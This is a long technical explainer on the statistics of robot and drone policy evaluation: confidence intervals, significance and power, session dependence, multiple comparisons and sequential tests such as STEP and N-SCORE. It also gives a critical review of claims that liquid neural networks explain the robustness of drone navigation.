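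The binomial model assumes that every flight has the same chance of success, p, and that the flights are independent, so that once p is known, the result of one flight doesn't help predict the result of another. Unequal chances cause little error if the mix of conditions is fixed, as with the balanced starting positions at MIT. Suppose a policy always succeeded in the 14 flights with the chair in the centre and had a 50 percent chance in each of the other 26. It would average 27 successes, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 2.55 flights, compared with 2.96 in the binomial model. The model would slightly overstate the uncertainty, and the success rate would be an average for that mix of starting positions. Dependence between flights usually makes the model understate the uncertainty, and the error can be much larger.

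### A range for the true rate

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 percent of repeated experiments. The simplest method takes the observed rate p̂ from n flights and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It works badly for small samples: nine successes in ten flights give a range of 71 to 109 percent, and ten out of ten give 100 percent with no uncertainty.

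The Wilson interval avoids these results by asking which true rates are compatible with the count. It keeps every p for which the observed rate lies within z standard deviations, that is, |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Squaring both sides and solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For the CfC on the patio, p̂ is 0.675 and n is 40. The first two terms add up to 0.723, the part after the ± sign is 0.153 and the divisor is 1.096. The interval therefore runs from 0.570/1.096 to 0.876/1.096, or 52 to 80 percent.

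| CfC test | Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Lawn | 36 of 40 | 90% | 77–96% |
| Urban Patio | 27 of 40 | 67.5% | 52–80% |
| Range test, 20 m | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| Range test, 30 m | 2 of 10 | 20% | 6–51% |

The lawn and the 20-metre range test have the same observed rate, but the interval for ten flights is twice as wide as the interval for forty. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) give a rule of thumb in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, a study of how to compare robot policies from few trials. With at least 36 trials and an observed rate between 25 and 75 percent, the interval is roughly the observed rate plus or minus 1/√n, where n is the number of trials. For 40 flights, that is 16 percentage points either way, and halving this margin would take four times as many flights.

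Small samples remain common in recent work. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation*, Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza (2026) trained a policy to fly to the viewpoint from which a photograph was taken. It succeeded in 82.3 percent of 1,000 simulated flights and in 21 of 25 real flights (84 percent) in an indoor arena. The 95 percent confidence interval for the real flights runs from 65 to 94 percent, so the true success rate in the arena could be well below the simulated one, even though the two measured rates are almost equal.

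A confidence interval accounts for chance variation but not for the choice of scoring rule. Nascivera and colleagues tested an earlier system, SIGN, for comparison. SIGN steers at a constant height. It succeeded in 1.1 percent of the simulated flights under their rule, which required the drone to come within 15 centimetres and 10 degrees of the goal view and almost stop. Under SIGN's original rule, which allowed 1 metre and 25 degrees and ignored height, it succeeded in 53 percent. With 1,000 flights, the interval around either figure is narrow, but the success rates under the two rules differ by more than 50 percentage points.

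### Flights without a failure

The NCP succeeded in all 40 flights in the Training Woods, which doesn't mean that it never fails there. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 40 successes in a row is p⁴⁰. To find the lowest rate that remains plausible, set this probability to 5 percent:

p⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.928

A policy that fails in 7.2 percent of flights would have a 5 percent chance of a perfect record over forty flights. At 95 percent confidence, the NCP's true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 7 percent. This bound is one-sided because only high failure rates are in question. The two-sided Wilson interval extends to almost 9 percent.

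If a larger sample of n flights has no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent, a team would need 59 flights without a failure. It would need 299 to show that the rate is below 1 percent.

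Long runs without failure are also more common than they may seem. Holiday Robotics' *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a simulator for industrial robots, gives the example of a robot that succeeds in 95 percent of jobs. If the results are independent, it has a 36 percent chance of completing 20 jobs in a row. A drone that crashes on average once in 20 flights would have the same chance of completing 20 flights without a crash.

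In the study by Lee and colleagues, the drone made 20 outdoor flights and covered 589 metres without a collision. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on its collision rate is therefore 13.9 percent per flight. This barely excludes the failure rate in the team's own simulator, where the policy failed in 14 percent of 1,350 trials. The two figures measure different things, however, because the simulated failures included flights that ran out of time, and the simulated scenes included mazes and dead ends.

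Collision risk can also be measured per metre flown. If the risk is the same for every metre, 589 metres without a collision put an upper bound of about 3/589 on it, or roughly five collisions per kilometre. But the risk probably differs between the arena and the forest. The five forest flights were longer, at 22 to 75 metres, and made up 281 of the 589 metres. On their own, they are consistent with a collision rate of up to 45 percent per flight, or about one collision per 94 metres. For the 15 arena flights, the upper bound is 18 percent per flight. Average speeds ranged from 0.7 to 2.7 metres per second across the 20 flights, so even flights in the same setting did not repeat a single test.

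### Comparing two policies

At 30 metres, the CfC succeeded in two of ten flights and the LSTM in none. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two networks were equally good. It assumes that exactly two of the 20 flights succeed and that every pair of flights is equally likely to be those two. There are 190 possible pairs. Both flights belong to the CfC in 45 of them and to the LSTM in another 45, so the probability is 90/190, or 0.47.

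This probability is called a p-value. Researchers often call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. With a p-value of 0.47, the two successes provide almost no evidence that the CfC is better at this distance. A network would need at least five successes in ten flights to differ significantly from a network that had none.

The table applies the test to other results from the MIT flights and to the forest policy trained with and without relighting:

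| Comparison | Successes | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CfC and LSTM, 30 m | 2 of 10 and 0 of 10 | 0.47 |
| CfC and LSTM, 20 m | 9 of 10 and 0 of 10 | 0.0001 |
| With and without relighting, twilight | 8 of 10 and 3 of 10 | 0.07 |
| CfC and LSTM, lawn | 36 of 40 and 25 of 40 | 0.008 |
| CfC and LSTM, patio | 27 of 40 and 11 of 40 | 0.0007 |
| NCP and LSTM, patio | 21 of 40 and 11 of 40 | 0.04 |
| CfC and NCP, patio | 27 of 40 and 21 of 40 | 0.25 |

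Ten flights per policy are enough to show a difference as large as nine successes against none. In twilight, the policy with relighting had a success rate 50 percentage points higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 7 percent of experiments with the same total number of successes. Relighting may well help in twilight, but another ten flights per policy could make the evidence much stronger or much weaker.

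On the patio, chance alone would rarely produce a lead as large as the CfC's over the LSTM, provided that the flights were independent. The CfC's lead over the NCP is much less certain. The p-values show only whether a gap is larger than chance would usually produce. They don't explain why one network did better.

Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant, so checking for overlap can't replace a test. On the patio, the NCP's interval runs from 37 to 67 percent and the LSTM's from 16 to 43 percent. These overlap, but the p-value is below 0.05. For the true rates to be equal, the NCP's would have to be near the bottom of its interval and the LSTM's near the top of its own, and both happening together is less likely than either happening alone.

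Fisher's test is conservative with small samples because the successes can be split between the two conditions in only a few ways, so the p-value can only change in large steps. Barnard's test, which does not treat the total number of successes as fixed, is more likely to detect a real difference. A team should choose its test before the flights, since trying several and reporting the smallest p-value makes false findings more likely.

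### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

The p-value of 0.25 for the comparison between the CfC and the NCP could mean that they are equally good on the patio, or that 40 flights each were too few to detect a difference. A 95 percent interval for the difference, built from their two Wilson intervals, runs from 6 percentage points in the NCP's favour to 34 in the CfC's. The results are therefore compatible with equal success rates and with a 30-point advantage for the CfC.

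The chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size is called its power. Suppose one policy truly succeeds in 60 percent of flights and another in 70 percent. The approximate number of flights per policy needed for 80 percent power is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit on false positives and the 0.84 from the required power. With rates of 0.6 and 0.7, the formula gives 356 flights per policy, and Fisher's test would need slightly more. With 40 flights per policy, the power is only about 15 percent, so a team would miss the difference in roughly six experiments out of seven.

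| True success rates | Flights per policy for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 |
| 45% and 75% | 41 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |

Forty flights per policy can reliably detect differences of about 30 percentage points in the middle of the scale, and ten flights differences of about 60. Many practical improvements are smaller than that.

Snyder and colleagues ran into this limit with a robot arm that had to place a carrot on a plate. They tested one policy with distracting objects present in 20 percent of trials and then in 40 percent. Its success rate was 68 percent with fewer distractors and 59 percent with more. They also compared it with a second policy, which succeeded in 76 percent of trials against the first one's 68. After 100 trials in each condition, none of the statistical tests they tried could settle either comparison. They calculated that if the true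 rates equalled the observed ones, even a near-optimal test given those rates in advance would have only about a 50 percent chance of reaching a decision after 200 trials per condition. An 80 percent chance would require about 500 trials per condition. They conclude that distractors may still have reduced the first policy's success.

To show that two policies are about equally good, a team has to decide beforehand on a margin, the largest difference it would ignore. The confidence interval for the difference must then lie entirely within that margin. If both policies truly succeed in 65 percent of flights and the margin is 10 points, a standard equivalence test needs about 390 flights per policy for 80 percent power. That is at least as many flights as the team would need to detect a 10-point difference.

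### Flights that share a session

Forty flights on one patio are unlikely to be fully independent. Flights in the same session share the wind, the light and the exact position of the chair, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Holiday Robotics similarly notes that when nobody resets the scene between a robot's jobs, objects left by one job can affect the next.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike flights in a session are. At zero, flights in the same session are no more alike than flights in different sessions. At one, every session consists entirely of successes or entirely of failures. For sessions of m flights each, the effective sample size is

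n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a team flies 40 trials as eight sessions of five, and outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 40 flights estimate the success rate about as precisely as 18 independent flights would.

A correlation of 0.3 implies large differences between sessions. A policy with an average success rate of 67.5 percent would show this correlation if its chance of success were 93 percent in half of the sessions (calm days, for example) and 42 percent in the other half (windy days). The interval for 27 successes in 40 flights would then widen from 52–80 percent to about 45–84 percent.

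More flights in the same sessions would add little. If the team doubled each session to ten flights, its 80 flights would be worth about 22 independent ones. Spreading 80 flights over 16 sessions of five would make them worth about 36. Even an unlimited number of flights in eight sessions would be worth only 8/0.3, or about 27, because the team would still have sampled only eight kinds of weather. If the team flew all 40 trials in a single session, they would be worth about three independent flights, and the team could not use them to measure how much sessions differ.

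Dependence also affects comparisons between networks. If the CfC and the LSTM each had an effective sample of 18 on the patio, their success rates would correspond to about 12 of 18 and 5 of 18, and the p-value from Fisher's test would rise from 0.0007 to 0.04. This adjustment is right only if the networks flew in separate sessions. If both flew in every session, comparing them within each session can be more precise than pooling all the flights.

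The same problem can affect simulation. Nascivera and colleagues ran their 1,000 simulated flights in 100 buildings, ten flights in each. If the flights were independent, the interval for the 82.3 percent success rate would run from 80 to 85 percent. If the outcomes of flights in the same building had a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 flights would provide about as much information as 270 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 77–86 percent. The study doesn't report the correlation, but a team with the results for each building could calculate it.

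### Many comparisons and early stopping

A p-value below 0.05 is weaker evidence if it is the smallest of many. Six networks form 15 pairs, so the four MIT sites allow 60 comparisons. If all the networks were equally good and each test had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the expected number of false positives would be three. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 95 percent (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). They are not independent, because the same CfC flights appear in several pairs, but the risk is still high.

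*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), a paper on ranking robot policies, notes that the number of pairs to compare grows quickly. M policies form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of policies from six to 12 gives 66 pairs instead of 15. The simplest way to control the chance of even one false verdict, known as the family-wise error rate, is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 percent by the number of tests.

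For the 15 comparisons on the patio, each p-value would have to be below 0.0033 to be significant. The CfC's lead over the LSTM, at 0.0007, meets that limit and also the limit of 0.00083 for all 60 comparisons. The NCP's lead over the LSTM, at 0.04, does not. On the lawn, the CfC's lead over the LSTM, at 0.008, also misses the limit if all 15 pairs there are counted. But the correction depends on which questions the team set out to answer, and the lawn result would be significant if the team had named it as its only comparison before the flights.

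Strict limits also reduce power, the chance of detecting a real difference. Holm's procedure is a correction that loses less power. It tests the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the limit each time one passes. If the team had planned to compare only the CfC, the NCP and the LSTM on the patio, the smallest p-value, 0.0007, would pass its limit of 0.05/3, or 0.017. The NCP's 0.04 would still fail, because the next limit would be 0.05/2, or 0.025.

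Stopping when the results look good causes a similar problem. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 60 percent, and a team plans ten flights but stops after five if at least four have succeeded. Over many such experiments, the reported success rate would average 64 percent, because the team stops early only after a lucky start, when the remaining flights would on average have lowered the rate.

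The effect on significance tests is larger. If a team runs a standard test at the 5 percent level at five equally spaced points during an experiment, and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14 percent. In simulations, Snyder and colleagues found that repeating Barnard's test after each new result also pushed the false positive rate above the test's limit. In their carrot trials, the policy with the higher running success rate sometimes changed as trials accumulated, so a team could have determined which policy came out ahead by choosing when to stop.

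### Testing after every pair of trials

Sequential tests allow a team to look at every result without exceeding the permitted false-positive rate. The version by Snyder and colleagues, called STEP, works as follows:

1. Before any trial, the team sets the permitted false-positive rate, such as 5 percent, and the largest number of trials it is willing to run per policy.
2. It spreads the 5 percent over the planned trials as a risk budget. Snyder and colleagues gave every step an equal share.
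3. For each step, a computer calculates how likely every possible pair of success counts would be if the two policies were equally good. It repeats this for about 100 possible values of their shared success rate.
4. The computer marks as many pairs of counts as it can as stopping points, while keeping the chance of a false verdict within the budget released so far for all those values.
5. The team runs one trial of each policy and looks up the new counts. If they are a stopping point, it declares one policy better. Otherwise it runs another pair, until it reaches the maximum and stops without a verdict.

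Suppose each policy gets at most 50 trials, so each pair of trials releases 0.05/50, or 0.001, from the budget of 0.05. The new policy succeeds and the old one fails in each of the first three pairs. If the policies were equally good, the probability of this result would be at most (0.5 × 0.5)³, or 0.016, reached when both have a 50 percent success rate. That exceeds the 0.003 released so far, so the team continues. After a fourth such pair, the maximum probability is 0.0039, just below the 0.004 released, and the team can stop. The actual method uses more of the budget by sometimes stopping at random when the counts are close to the limit.

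On real robot arms, STEP saved many trials when the difference in success rates was large. Two versions of a towel-folding policy, one trained for longer than the other, succeeded in 56 and 92 percent of 50 trials each. STEP would have distinguished them after 19 trials each. A policy for cleaning up a spill succeeded in 80 percent of trials with a familiar towel and mug, but only 28 percent with new ones. STEP detected this drop after eight trials per condition when the maximum was 50 and after 13 when it was 500, so the higher limit added only five trials per condition.

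STEP's reported saving of up to 32 percent is relative to other sequential tests, not to a fixed number of trials. It matches the result for a simulated cube-stacking task in which the two policies succeeded in 0 and 3 percent of trials. STEP needed 225 trials per policy on that task, and its nearest competitor needed 329. On another simulated task, STEP needed slightly more trials than a competitor, 131 compared with 125. With a maximum of 100 trials per policy, all the tests had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting the difference in the hardest comparisons.

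STEP assumes that each trial ends in success or failure, that trials are independent and that the mix of conditions stays the same throughout. Snyder and colleagues randomised the order of their real trials and tried to keep the lighting constant. A drone team working outdoors could fly both policies in every session, but trials within a session would still be dependent, and STEP does not correct for that. A verdict reached after eight trials per condition also leaves both success rates very uncertain, and stopping early tends to exaggerate the difference between them.

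### Scores between failure and success

Under pass-or-fail scoring, a drone that stops 3 metres from the chair gets the same score as one that flies off in the wrong direction. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extends sequential testing to any score between 0 and 1. In a range test, for example, the score could be the fraction of the distance to the chair that the drone covered.

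Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running number that represents the evidence for the new policy. It starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the computer multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's score and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1. The computer sets the weight using earlier trials only. The number grows when the new policy scores higher and shrinks when it scores lower. The team stops when the number reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-positive rate. For 5 percent, the limit is 20.

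This rule limits false positives because the multiplier averages at most 1 if the new policy is no better than the old one. The evidence then doesn't tend to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds no matter when the team checks the results, so the team can add trials later without starting again.

Suppose for simplicity that the weight is fixed at 0.5. The new policy always covers 80 percent of the distance to the chair and the old one 40 percent, but neither ever reaches it. Each pair of flights multiplies the evidence by 1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 1.2, so the evidence passes 20 after 17 pairs. A pass-or-fail test could never separate the two policies, because both would fail every flight.

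Snyder and colleagues report that, on existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size, and up to 50 percent fewer than sequential tests of success or failure. Like STEP, N-SCORE assumes independent trials. The scores must lie within known limits but can follow any distribution.

However, the method compares average scores, and the policy with the higher average may not succeed more often. Suppose policy A always covers 80 percent of the distance to the chair but never arrives, while policy B reaches the chair in half of its flights and goes nowhere in the rest. A has the higher average score, 0.8 against 0.5, but a team that needs the drone to arrive would choose B. The team should therefore set the scoring rule before the flights and report the success rate alongside the average score.

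For more than two policies, Badithela and colleagues combine N-SCORE with a correction for multiple comparisons. After deciding one pair, the method transfers that pair's share of the permitted error to the undecided pairs and directs new trials towards the policies in them. If the CfC beats the NCP and the NCP beats the LSTM, no further flights are needed to rank the CfC above the LSTM. In their tests, the method needed up to 50 percent fewer real-robot trials than other methods with the same kind of error guarantee. Testers can use simulation results to choose the initial division of the permitted error, but they must do so before the first real trial.

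## Whether the network architecture explains the result

Chahine and colleagues attribute their results to the design of the networks. In their abstract, they call liquid networks causal and conclude that this level of robustness is "exclusive to liquid networks". The argument depends on four premises:

1. The differences in success rate are real and not due to chance.
2. The networks differed only in their architecture, the type of equations and connections inside them.
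3. The one trained network that flew for each architecture is typical of that architecture.
4. Liquid networks did better because they capture the causal structure of the task, so they steer by the chair and ignore the scenery.

The first premise is well supported for the CfC's lead over the LSTM on the patio, unless flights in the same session were very similar. The support is weaker for liquid networks as a group, because the NCP's lead over the LSTM on the patio was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the LSTM was slightly ahead on the lawn.

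### What else differed between the networks

The team trained all six networks on the same recordings, put visual layers of the same design in front of each, gave each architecture 40 rounds of automatic tuning and balanced the starting positions. These controls rule out simple alternative explanations, such as the liquid networks having had more training images.

Tuning can still favour one architecture. The search algorithm chose new settings, such as the learning rate, based on earlier results. After the first three rounds, it abandoned settings whose error was still high at the tenth pass through the data, so it may have discarded some that make a network learn slowly but perform better in the end. The team also fixed some settings by hand to shorten the search. Several members had helped to develop liquid networks and may have unintentionally picked better values for them than for the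 other designs. *Optimizing liquid neural networks* (2024), a comparison of liquid networks with an LSTM on a video game, steering prediction and solar forecasting, also emphasises how much such settings matter.

The search ranked settings by their error on recorded data, which can be a poor predictor of flight performance. In *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues (2021) trained several networks to fly a simulated drone to a red cube. An ODE-RNN and an NCP had the same average error on recordings from a simulated neighbourhood, but in simulated flight the ODE-RNN reached the cube in 18 percent of 50 runs and the NCP in 48 percent. Choosing settings by recorded error could therefore favour an LSTM that imitates the recordings slightly better over one that flies better.

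The networks may also have differed in size. Chahine and colleagues list the number of trainable parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in a supplementary table, but the main text does not say that they matched it across networks. In the 2024 follow-up, Quach and colleagues used liquid networks with 34 neurons and an LSTM about 25 times as large. A large network can more easily memorise details of its training scenes, so a small LSTM might have transferred better. But size does not explain every result. Vorbach and colleagues kept the parameter counts within the same range, and their LSTM reached the cube in only 24 percent of runs, half the NCP's rate.

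The networks also differed in their wiring. Both liquid networks at MIT had sparse connections in four layers, so their advantage could come from the sparse wiring instead of the liquid equations. Testing a fully connected liquid network, or a sparsely connected conventional one, would help separate the two explanations.

The order of the flights could also matter. The main text of the 2023 paper does not state whether the networks took turns or flew in separate blocks. At two minutes per flight, including the return to the starting point, the 240 flights at one site would take eight hours, so the weather could easily have changed between the first network and the last. To keep this from affecting the ranking, a team can fly 40 rounds, testing each of the six networks once per round, in random order and from the same starting position.

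### Forty flights of one trained network

Training starts from random weights and presents randomly altered data in random order, so two runs with the same settings produce different networks. For each architecture, Chahine and colleagues flew the network whose settings had the lowest error in the search, and they do not report training and flying further copies. The 40 flights at a site therefore measure how often that particular network succeeds, but give little evidence of how often a retrained copy would.

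Retrained copies of the same network can perform very differently. Quach and colleagues retrained a liquid network five times in simulation, and the copies averaged between 4 and 94 consecutive targets.

Suppose the true success rates of retrained copies have a standard deviation of s around an average of p. If a team trains k copies and divides n flights equally among them, the standard error of the estimated average (its typical error) is

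√(s²/k + (p(1 − p) − s²)/n)

More flights shrink only the second term. If s is 15 percentage points, a team that flies one copy can't reduce the typical error below 15 points, however many flights it makes.

On the patio, the CfC led the LSTM by 40 points. Suppose the two architectures were equally good, with an average success rate of 47.5 percent and the same 15-point spread between copies. With one copy of each and 40 flights per copy, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 24 points, and a gap of 40 points or more would occur about 9 percent of the time. With eight copies of each and five flights per copy, the standard deviation would be about 13 points, and a gap that large would occur about 0.2 percent of the time. Both designs use 40 flights per architecture, but the second gives much better evidence about the architectures. The 15-point spread is an assumption,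 because one network per architecture isn't enough to calculate the real figure.

The two liquid networks provide a little evidence that architecture explains the result. The team trained them separately, and they came first and second on the patio, which would happen one time in 15 if the order of the six networks were random. On the lawn, they came first and third.

The range test, the hiking test and the moving-chair test do not settle whether the architecture explains the result, because the team ran them with networks it had already trained. If the trained CfC happened to be unusually good for its architecture, it would do unusually well in all three.

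Because the code and recordings are public, a group without the drone could carry out a form of replication by training 20 copies of each architecture and running the offline stress test on all of them. This would show how much the copies differ on that test, but not how they fly.

### How a liquid network updates its state

The NCP consists of liquid time-constant (LTC) neurons. The state x of each neuron changes according to

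dx/dt = −[1/τ + f] × x + f × A

Here τ is a fixed time constant, A is a learned constant, and f is a small learned function of the current input and the states of the neurons. The first term pulls the state towards zero, and the second pushes it towards A. Because f appears in both terms, the input affects both how fast the state changes and the value it moves towards.

If a neuron has τ = 1 second and A = 1, and the input holds f at 0.25, its state approaches 0.25/(1 + 0.25), or 0.2, with a time constant of 0.8 seconds. If a different input raises f to 4, the state approaches 0.8 with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, so the neuron responds four times as fast. "Liquid" refers to this changing time constant.

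The CfC's direct formula is

x(t) = σ(−f × t) × g + [1 − σ(−f × t)] × h

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, t is the elapsed time, and f, g and h are the outputs of three learned networks that share their first layers. In the version of the formula in *Infrastructure-based End-to-End Learning and Prevention of Driver Failure* (2023), all three networks take the previous state and the current input. The new state is a mixture of g and h in proportions that depend on f and t. If f is 2, the mixture is 45 percent g after a tenth of a second and 12 percent g after one second.

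An LSTM also adjusts its memory to its input, using a forget gate that controls how much old content it keeps at each step. Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, describe the liquid time constant as a forget gate that depends on the state and the input, so the two designs are alike in this respect. One difference is that the CfC's formula includes the elapsed time, while a standard LSTM treats every step as equally long.

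### What the proof about causality covers

The claim that liquid networks are causal comes from a proposition by Vorbach and colleagues. They compare the LTC equation with a dynamic causal model, a type of model from brain research. In its simple form, such a model is

dx/dt = (K + I × B) × x + C × I

where x describes the state of the system and I its input. K describes how the parts of the system influence one another, B how the input changes those influences, and C how the input acts on the state directly. Researchers can use the model to calculate what happens when they intervene, for example by changing the input.

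The proposition states that an LTC network is a dynamic causal model if f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Chahine and colleagues add that f must be bounded and always increasing. The proof has two steps:

- The equation has exactly one solution from any starting state, so the present state and the inputs determine what the network does next.
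- Differentiating the equation produces terms that correspond to B and C, and these depend on the network's weights. The weights can therefore control how the input affects the network.

Neither step refers to a chair, a tree or any training data. The proposition holds even for an untrained network with random weights, or one trained to fly into trees. It describes how the input influences the network's state, not whether the network has learned what matters in the world.

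If the chair stood in front of the same birch in every recording, one LTC network might learn to steer by the chair and another by the birch. Both would satisfy the proposition, but only the first would find the chair on a lawn without the birch. To ignore the birch, a network needs weights that cancel the birch's effect on its commands. The proof does not cover whether training produces such weights, which depends on the recordings, the training method and possibly the architecture.

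The proof also fits the flight results poorly. It concerns the differential equation that the NCP uses. The CfC, which had the highest success rates on the lawn and the patio, instead uses a formula that approximates the solution, with freely learned functions g and h. If the property in the proof were the main cause of robustness, the NCP should have done at least as well as the CfC.

Vorbach and colleagues contrast LTC networks with differential equations that have no input term and so can't respond to changes in the surroundings. But the LSTM and the ODE-RNN also received every new image, so this contrast does not explain their failures. A CT-GRU, a continuous-time network that the team did not class as causal, succeeded in 20 of 50 simulated flights to the red cube (40 percent). The NCP succeeded in only four more (48 percent).

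The original description of LTC networks was more cautious. *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (2020) notes only that the equation "might resemble" a dynamic causal model.

Chahine and colleagues also describe causal understanding in more practical terms. The task determines where the drone should be, and the drone's position determines what the camera sees. A policy should therefore command forward flight because the chair is still far away, not because recent images show the drone already moving forward. It should also respond to the chair rather than to scenery that happened to accompany it. They report that, with their augmented training data, almost all the networks met the first requirement but many failed the second.

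Success rates alone test these requirements only indirectly, because a policy can succeed on a lawn by ignoring scenery, correcting its errors quickly or coping better with wind. A more direct test would replace the background in recorded images, leave the chair unchanged and measure how much each network's commands change. To test whether the liquid time constant is responsible, the team could also remove f from the decay term of the equation, which leaves an ordinary continuous-time network with a fixed time constant. If copies of the network without the liquid term were as robust as copies with it, the liquid time constant would not explain the result.

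### What the saliency maps show

The team's other evidence for causal understanding comes from saliency maps, which it computed with a method called VisualBackProp:

1. An image passes through the visual layers. Each layer produces many grids of numbers, which show where it has detected certain patterns.
2. A computer averages the grids within each layer, so that every layer has a single map of its activity.
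3. Starting from the last layer, it enlarges the map to the size of the map before it and multiplies the two.
4. It repeats this until it reaches the first layer, where the result marks regions of the original image.

A region of a map is bright if it strongly activates the visual layers throughout. According to Chahine and colleagues, the maps of the two liquid networks were much more sensitive to the chair from the start of the flight than those of the other networks. Each network's visual layers learned together with its recurrent part, so the team argues that the clearer maps show the liquid part helped the visual layers learn better features.

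That is a reasonable argument about the visual layers, but the saliency calculation leaves out the recurrent part and the steering commands. If an engineer replaced the recurrent part of a trained policy with a program that always turns left, the saliency map for any image would stay the same. The map can therefore show that the visual layers respond to the chair, but not that the policy steers by it.

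In two of the team's flights at new sites, the LSTM's visual layers detected the chair, but the drone still lost it. Chahine and colleagues suggest that the cause was a distraction in the surroundings or a mismatch between the network's visual and recurrent parts, and that these parts are better aligned in liquid networks. The maps can't confirm this, because they cover only one of the two parts. The team also found that image augmentation greatly improved the maps of all the networks, but some still didn't fly well at new sites.

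A common check on a saliency method is to replace a network's trained weights with random ones and compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, it may show only edges and strong contrasts. For VisualBackProp, this check is informative only for the visual layers, because the method doesn't use the weights of the recurrent part.

Farsang and Grosu tested a different property, the stability of the maps under noise. They trained nine types of small network on a human driver's recordings to keep a car in its lane, with three training runs per type, and compared maps from clean and noisy images. Newer liquid designs had the most stable maps. Grosu co-authored the original work on liquid networks, so the test is not independent. Stability alone doesn't show that a map is correct, since a map that always marked the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable.

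Their results also show that a network with a clearer map does not necessarily imitate the driver more accurately. In winter images, the LSTM's map marked areas beside the road, while the LTC network's map was more focused on the road itself. Yet the LSTM imitated the driver more accurately on average, with a validation error of 0.145 compared with 0.181 for the LTC network. When the team gave more weight to sharp turns, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.011 for the LSTM and 0.010 for the LTC network.

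A team could test which part of the policy causes the difference in flight by freezing the CfC policy's trained visual layers and training a new LSTM on their output. If the new policy flew as well as the CfC policy, the visual layers would account for most of the advantage. If it still flew away from a chair that its visual layers had detected, the recurrent part would be the more likely cause.

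### Whether the robustness is exclusive to liquid networks

Chahine and colleagues compared two liquid networks with four others. Two of those four, the GRU-ODE and the TCN, failed to learn the task, which left only the LSTM and the ODE-RNN as working alternatives. The results can show that the CfC was more robust than these networks, but not that only liquid networks are this robust, because there are other designs that the team never flew.

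The comparison omits some obvious candidates. The paper cites evidence that very large networks transfer well to new tasks, but excludes them because they are too slow for a computer on a drone. That is a good practical reason to leave them out of the flights, but they might be just as robust. The team also did not combine the conventional networks with visual layers pretrained on a large and varied collection of photographs, which might have made the lawn less unfamiliar.

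The claim is also too broad about the liquid networks. The abstract applies it to both the network that uses the differential equation and the one that uses the closed formula, as Kao's thesis abstract did a year earlier. But on the lawn, the network that uses the differential equation succeeded less often than the LSTM.

### A test by another group

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a Shenzhen group that shares no authors with the MIT work, have since tested liquid networks on drones in *LNN-Fly*. They used LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, instead of a camera. They tested what happens when the policy runs at a different rate from the one used in training, or when its sensor data is out of date, but they did not test new scenery.

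Their own design, LNN-Fly, is a modified liquid network with an extra term that makes the network forget old information faster near hazards. The team compared it with a standard CfC, an LSTM and a version of LNN-Fly that always assumed an interval of a thirtieth of a second, whatever the real interval was. All four learned to fly at 30 updates per second. The table gives their successes in 20 simulated flights among 100 obstacles at 4 metres per second:

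| Updates per second | New LiDAR scan | LNN-Fly | LNN-Fly with fixed interval | Standard CfC | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | every update | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | every fifth update | 18 | 19 | 17 | 11 |
| 8 | every update | 18 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| 8 | every fifth update | 13 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| 5 | every update | 12 | 5 | 10 | catastrophic failure |
| alternating 30 and 5 | every third update | 14 | 7 | 14 | catastrophic failure |

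The version with a fixed interval is a useful control because it has the same architecture as LNN-Fly but receives the wrong elapsed time. At five updates per second, the wrong time reduced successes from 12 to five. Much of the liquid networks' advantage at low rates therefore depends on knowing how much time has passed, which has nothing to do with recognising the cause of a pilot's commands. An LSTM that also received the elapsed time would have been a fairer comparison.

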